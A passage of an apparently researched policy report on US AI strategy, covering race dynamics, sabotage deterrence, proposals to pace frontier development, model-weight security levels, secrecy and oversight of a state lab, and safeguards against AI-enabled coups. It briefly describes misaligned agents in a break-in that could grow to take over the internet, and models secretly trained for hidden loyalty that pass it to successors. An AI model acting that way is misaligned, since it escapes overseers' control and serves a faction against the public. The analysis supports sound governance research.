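The payoffs in the case for racing form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In the revised version of the payoffs, a country gains nothing extra by racing against a restrained rival, because even the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke a war, and winning may not bring dominance.

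The revised numbers support the argument against racing less than they seem to, because a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. A cautious government might therefore race in case its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also need the claim that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. That is plausible, since an American crash programme would give Chinese leaders a good reason to start their own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say a country can try to stop its rival from racing, through agreements that inspectors can check or through threats.

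### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think China would attack an American Manhattan Project for AI before it was finished. They reason that satellites could easily see a huge computing site in the desert, and that China would be threatened whether the project succeeded or failed. Success might allow the United States to dominate China, and losing control of the AI would put everyone in danger.

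They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly damage a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the site's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. A government that expected this would have little reason to try for a monopoly. The three men say that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, and that it could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

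To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments make clear what they would attack and how. It also calls for data centres built far from cities, better tools for cyber sabotage, and inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. It still recommends that the United States compete with China by making chips at home and adopting AI in its armed forces.

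The warning about provocation is more convincing than the claim that deterrence already works. Since the paper came out in March 2025, American companies have openly built larger clusters and trained much better models, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. Chinese leaders may not see commercial models as an attempt at world domination, in which case a declared state project might alarm them more than an equally large private one. But they may also doubt that sabotage would work, or fear retaliation.

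Sabotage might not stop progress for long either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware a developer needs, so attacks on large data centres would do little more than delay development. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet also set back Iran's programme without ending it.

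They also worry about escalation. State projects would improve their defences, partly by using AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If rivals could no longer sabotage a project through hacking or insiders, they would have only missiles left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other considers intolerable, which is difficult when AI capabilities change every few months.

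Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence altogether, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which is riskier. They prefer cooperation, with verification and penalties for cheating, but leave open how likely governments are to agree to it.

### The hope of a deliberate slowdown

A race gives each participant a reason not to slow down alone, but a government can make all the developers in its country slow down together. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies made this case in the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They feared that automated research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

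The letter did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that its signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both issued supportive statements.

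In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in and thought a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The companies need the state for the second step because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as an illegal cartel.

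Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers could use the extra time to study these models. This answers, at least for now, the argument that safety research needs constant progress at the frontier.

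Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are less certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they want the government to prepare for it. They would first set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes seriously risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. They rule out measures that would be expensive if the danger never appeared, that would penalise careful companies, or that officials could easily misuse to concentrate power. They also want a longer American lead over China, which would give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

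The administration disagreed. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said on 12 October that slowing American development would not stop adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk. But he wanted companies to test their products and the government to be able to check the results independently. In Townhall, Thayer of the America First Policy Institute praised the September accord for adding safety standards without halting AI development while China continued.

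AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible where they train on American models' answers, but slower American progress would not affect discoveries they make themselves. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and protect models better against theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

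Those conditions make cooperation harder. China's state-run Global Times called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The official US–China dialogue has not produced an agreement on pace.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for a federal law. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might overtake the United States. The law would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. It would also let a qualified agency block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but gives no numbers for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para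 frenar la IA de frontera*.

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and the agency could extend the period. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

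A 90-day wait would usually delay progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the older model. Suppose the new model would let them work 25% faster. In 90 days with the old one, they would do what takes 72 days with the new one (90 ÷ 1.25), so they would lose 18 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose 45 days. The wait would therefore have little effect while AI helped only a little, but a much larger one as AI took over the research.

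The proposal has critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, wrote that Amodei had plans for controlling AI but not the officials who would regulate it. He also thinks large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Representative Greg Casar considers a slowdown too weak, and he and Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

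The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory tests but doubts they would have much force. He says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei is more cautious about the lead, saying American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

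Anthropic is still running smaller experiments during its delay, which will make up for part of the lost time, though it may extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Its competitors have not paused their releases. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic may fall behind without slowing frontier development much.

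## Secrecy, theft and oversight

A lead in AI lasts only as long as rivals cannot copy the leader's models. The risk of theft is therefore one of the main arguments for a state laboratory, since a government can guard a site, investigate its staff and threaten foreign spies in ways that a company cannot. But the same measures would shut out journalists, judges, outside researchers and most of Congress, who might otherwise notice if the laboratory became careless or its leaders abused their power.

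### What a thief needs

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copied the finished weights would need only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which they might be able to work out from the weights. In 2024, the computing cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

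Someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards. A stolen copy of Claude Fable 5, for example, would probably have given a foreign government the hacking skills of the restricted Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not have monitored the copy or switched it off.

There is no public record of a government stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. But many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of from the best-equipped states had never become public. Insiders are also a proven risk. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

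RAND's report defines five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Four |
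| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

RAND's security scale is least certain at the top. Some of RAND's experts thought security level 3 (SL3) measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

No frontier company appears to claim SL5. Google DeepMind's April 2026 policy sets a standard of "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk. This is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Anthropic applies ASL-3, the third level of its own scale, to all its models. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic recommends that the industry reach RAND's SL4. The companies set these standards themselves, and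 the standards do not prove that a particular system would withstand an attack.

An outside speaker made a similar assessment in May 2025. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. In 2026 *After Mythos*, a set of proposals from the Washington think tank IAPS, still described most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. By then Anthropic had started several "moonshot" security projects, according to an April company update.

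### Why the highest level may need government help

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national-security community. Two years later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* revised part of that conclusion, saying that builders could now use proven technology to protect a trained model at SL5 while people use it. Such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor place to train models, because researchers constantly change their software.

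A company that also wanted SL5 for training would have to defend against an attacker comparable to an organisation of 1,000 people with up to $1 billion, several years to work and methods well ahead of public knowledge, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group advised by security chiefs from companies including OpenAI. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Secure buildings and chips take years to design, so preparation has to start much earlier.

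The draft's clearest reason for involving the government is staff vetting. A company can ask applicants to fill in a form modelled on the government's clearance form, but it cannot check the answers against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting would be good enough. The government also has secret information about planned attacks and can threaten to retaliate against another state.

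In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked a national strategy for deterring such attacks as the most important priority in AI security. The ranking may reflect who took part. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring Irregular business.

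Even if these experts are right, the government can help without owning a laboratory. It could share intelligence with private companies, vet their employees and pay for secure buildings. Federal officials have begun with technical advice. In August 2026 the standards agency NIST published draft recommendations for protecting AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

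### The price of a closed site

The draft SL5 standard would require employees with moderately sensitive jobs to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. More senior staff would also have to report travel plans, and the few with direct access to protected weights would face restrictions after leaving the company. Nobody could work alone in the most secure areas.

These rules might not affect most researchers. Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would need to work under SL5 conditions. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

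The draft standard would slow companies most when they train one model at several sites. It would keep each set of protected weights in a single building and sharply limit how much data could leave over the network, so staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training across distant sites infeasible, which could force a company to build one enormous data centre.

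Government vetting would probably hurt foreign researchers most, because a company can clear non-citizens under its own rules. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top AI researchers earned their first degree in China. Some of them have since become American citizens, but they might still face long investigations of relatives abroad.

Vetting can also harm innocent people. In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him.

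### What the Los Alamos spies carried out

Los Alamos had fences, guards and censored mail, but Soviet intelligence still had at least four sources there. Klaus Fuchs belonged to the British delegation. The other three were Americans: the physicist Theodore Hall, the Army machinist David Greenglass and the Army engineer Oscar Seborer. A ban on foreign staff would have excluded only one of the four.

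The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet program by a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium before they could use the design, whereas a government that stole an AI model's weights could run them within days on chips it already had.

The spies took ideas, which are much harder to contain than model weights. Suppose a secure site could send out only one megabit of data per second. Sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days (8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second), giving guards plenty of time to notice. A 40-kilobyte document explaining how the company trained the model would take a third of a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

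A closed site might therefore protect finished weights fairly well while its training methods leaked. It would protect the weights less well if the laboratory sold access to its model. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to put an AI system on the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. A laboratory could avoid that risk by serving only the government, but then taxpayers would have to replace the lost revenue.

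### What secrecy removes

State ownership would make AI research much easier to classify. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic discover doesn't meet any of these conditions. If their researchers worked for a state laboratory, officials could classify the same discoveries immediately.

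Outside researchers would be among the first to lose access. Amazon's staff found the weakness in Fable 5 because they could use the model, but only people with clearances could test a secret one. Foreign evaluators such as Britain's AISI would need special permission, and even close allies might not get it. British scientists helped design the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, but a 1946 American law cut Britain off from further nuclear secrets.

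The press could still publish leaks, at some risk. Bloomberg reported Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic within days, but if the letter had been classified, an employee who leaked it could have gone to prison. The government has also tried to stop publication, as in 1979, when it won a court order preventing the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

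Anthropic's lawsuits put many details of the Pentagon's AI purchases on the public record. But in a dispute over a classified laboratory, the government could ask a judge to keep evidence out under the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court approved this in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash sought the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said releasing the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about secret equipment but described poor maintenance.

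Congress can demand classified information, but usually only a few committees see the most sensitive parts. During the Second World War, most members voted for the Manhattan Project's money without knowing what it was for. When Harry Truman's Senate committee began asking about the Hanford plant in 1943, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman learned the details only after he became president.

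The public would still learn some things about a state laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration publishes criticism of the contractors that run the weapons laboratories, and Congress's auditors examine their spending. Private companies also conceal a great deal, but customers, competitors and independent researchers can test their commercial models. With a classified model, outsiders would have to rely mainly on what the government chose to publish.

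### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear technology and judged whether it was safe. A committee of 18 members of Congress supervised the commission. They could see information that other members could not, and the rest of Congress usually deferred to them. Over time the committee's members became some of nuclear power's strongest supporters.

When Congress opened reactors to private owners in 1954, it required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to decide which plants were safe enough to license. These jobs could conflict, because a strict safety ruling could delay a plant or make it more expensive, and the commission would then look worse at promoting nuclear power.

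The Atomic Energy Commission's handling of accident studies showed the danger of secrecy. In 1957 it published an estimate that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When it updated the study in the mid-1960s, reactors were bigger and the possible damage was much worse. The commission withheld the update until 1973 while continuing to license large plants.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict over fallout from its bomb tests. Thousands of sheep died after tests in Nevada in 1953, and ranchers sued. They lost in 1956, after government witnesses blamed other causes. In 1982 the same judge found that officials had deceived his court. An appeals court overturned that finding, but by then many people living near the test site no longer trusted the government.

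The commission's own experts helped end the arrangement. At public hearings that began in 1972, several said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed civilian reactors, and a separate agency took over research and weapons.

The reform left out the weapons plants, whose operators still answered to the agency that wanted their products. Congress did not create an independent safety board for them until 1988, and the board could make recommendations but not issue orders.

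The commission's record shows that an agency can hide safety information that would embarrass it, and that Congress can take two decades to separate the two jobs. It does not prove that combining them leads to disaster, since none of the commission's civilian power reactors had an accident that killed members of the public. A state AI laboratory that approved its own models would have the same conflict of interest. The Commerce Department already has a version of it, since it both promotes American AI exports and decides which models are too dangerous for foreigners.

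### One project or several

Forethought, a research group that studies how societies should prepare for advanced AI, published the most detailed comparison of a single Western AGI project with several competing ones, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The paper covers racing, information security and the concentration of power.

A merger would remove the race between American companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. But rivalry has benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's models and some publish safety research to appear more responsible. A government could instead restrain the companies through regulation.

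The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause before a dangerous step. But the project might become bureaucratic, China might merge its own companies in response, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to defend a pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on each. Supporters can also argue that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Forethought agrees that a single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, but it expects China to try harder and sooner to steal them. It thinks merging the projects would do more to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than to stop China.

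Forethought is most confident about how a single project would affect power. Such a project would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and it would probably be closer to the president, who can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its founders could require it to share models with private companies and accept outside checks. But a later government could cancel these rules, whereas competing companies have to offer customers good models to stay in business.

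Forethought says it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad. That guess depends on its judgements that the government could protect several companies at once, that regulation could restrain them, and that China would speed up in response to a merger. Forethought admits that its researchers are not security experts.

It also depends on how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a tenth but raised the risk of a small group seizing power by two percentage points, and that both outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the risk of losing control at 10% would reject the merger because that risk would fall by only one point, while someone who put it at 40% would accept because it would fall by four. These numbers are invented, but Forethought's researchers put the risk of disaster from uncontrolled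 AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates.

Events since 2024 have strengthened both sides of the argument. Forethought may have been too hopeful about governing several projects, because the companies' security still falls well short of SL5 and the main American commitments on pace and testing remain voluntary. The Hugging Face break-in also gives some reason to worry more about loss of control. But the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, which makes the concentration of power look more dangerous.

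Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project would train and test the largest models, then share slightly less capable versions with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The public would get some of the benefits of competition, though the central project would still hold the best system.

### How a small group could seize power

The fear of concentrated power rests on the observation that people who plan coups need many others to obey them. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

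*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing people who might refuse, because AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and programmers. It describes three dangers. A head of state or company could openly build systems that obey no one else. Someone at an AI developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and the model could pass that loyalty on when it helped build its successors. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military networks.

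A single secret project would make the last two easier, because fewer outsiders could inspect its models or use equally good ones to defend themselves. Having several companies would not remove the danger, because one could pull far ahead of the rest, or a government could persuade all of them to build obedient military systems. Anthropic's refusal to support lethal autonomous weapons offered limited protection against such systems, since the Pentagon could buy from other companies.

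This argument is partly speculative, because today's models cannot run an army. The danger also depends on how fast AI improves. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI can decide whether to share power at all. If progress were slower, voters and institutions would have more time to respond.

### Safeguards, and who could override them

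In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a state AGI project safer if the American government decides to build one. She takes no position on whether it should, and she does not cover concentration of power.

Her main idea is to make the project easier to stop than to restart. Any technical employee could halt a training run, and the president could also order a halt. Internal compliance and risk staff would get a written explanation within an hour, and the project's Board would learn of any credible threat within several more hours. After a serious warning, only the Board could allow training to resume, and it would need more than a simple majority.

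Congress would give the Board its powers by law. Its members would be civilian experts, perhaps chosen in the same way as members of the nuclear safety boards. The president nominates up to five people to each of those boards, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The project's technical staff would have to convince the Board that a model was safe before training it, using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems.

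The table adds published rules and shared models, two safeguards from the work on concentrated power. The last column lists the people best placed to defeat each safeguard, legally or in practice.

| Safeguard | What it would do | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff power to halt training | Stop a run before managers agree | Senior managers at first, then the Board |
| Safety Board | Block unsafe training and internal use | A president who dismissed its members, or Congress |
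| Special inspector general | Examine records and report to Congress | A president who dismissed the inspector |
| Separate risk team | Estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage | The Board, which could accept the risk |
| Dissent channel | Have an independent panel review a worker's warning | Leaders who chose a friendly panel or ignored its findings |
| Access for Congress | Let members question staff and see test results | A president who limited briefings to a few members |
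| Published rules for models | Say publicly what a model must refuse to do | Whoever controls its training |
| Shared models | Give other companies nearly equal systems | The project's leaders, or a later government |

A president who wanted to restart a dangerous training run might be able to replace the people blocking it. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in a single night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. That June, Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers the closest model for her Board's authority.

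The Board would also have little say over how the government used a model. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the Board's role as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategy to the executive branch. If the Board found that a model reliably obeyed instructions, it would have no clear authority to stop a president from using the model to spy on political opponents. Preventing that would require a separate law and someone outside the executive branch to enforce it.

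Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, is better protected because its head serves for 15 years and the president cannot dismiss him. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has enough AI expertise, but Congress could fund it to hire experts. Congress could also refuse to fund a project that withheld information. That threat is strong in principle, but lawmakers would be reluctant to carry it out if they believed China was about to overtake the United States.

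Whether staff raise warnings depends partly on legal protection. The NRC already lets a worker challenge a technical decision before a three-person panel, and Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative speak for an AI researcher who wanted to stay anonymous. But nobody has tested in court whether whistleblower laws protect people who use such channels. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which may be hard to prove for an AI model that has not yet caused harm. Hastings-Woodhouse would extend protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

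Published rules for how a model should behave would help outsiders most if they applied to every version. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to state that their models will not help anyone seize power illegally, even if the head of the company or the government asks. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish general rules for their models' behavior. But Anthropic has given the Pentagon a more permissive version of Claude, so the public rules do not fully describe what the government uses. Inspectors would have to compare the rules with the model running on classified networks, and they would need access that the president could not withdraw.

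Competing companies are a different kind of check because a president cannot simply dismiss them. They can hire people who leave a state project, test the project's claims and sell models to its critics. But the government can restrict what they sell, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.
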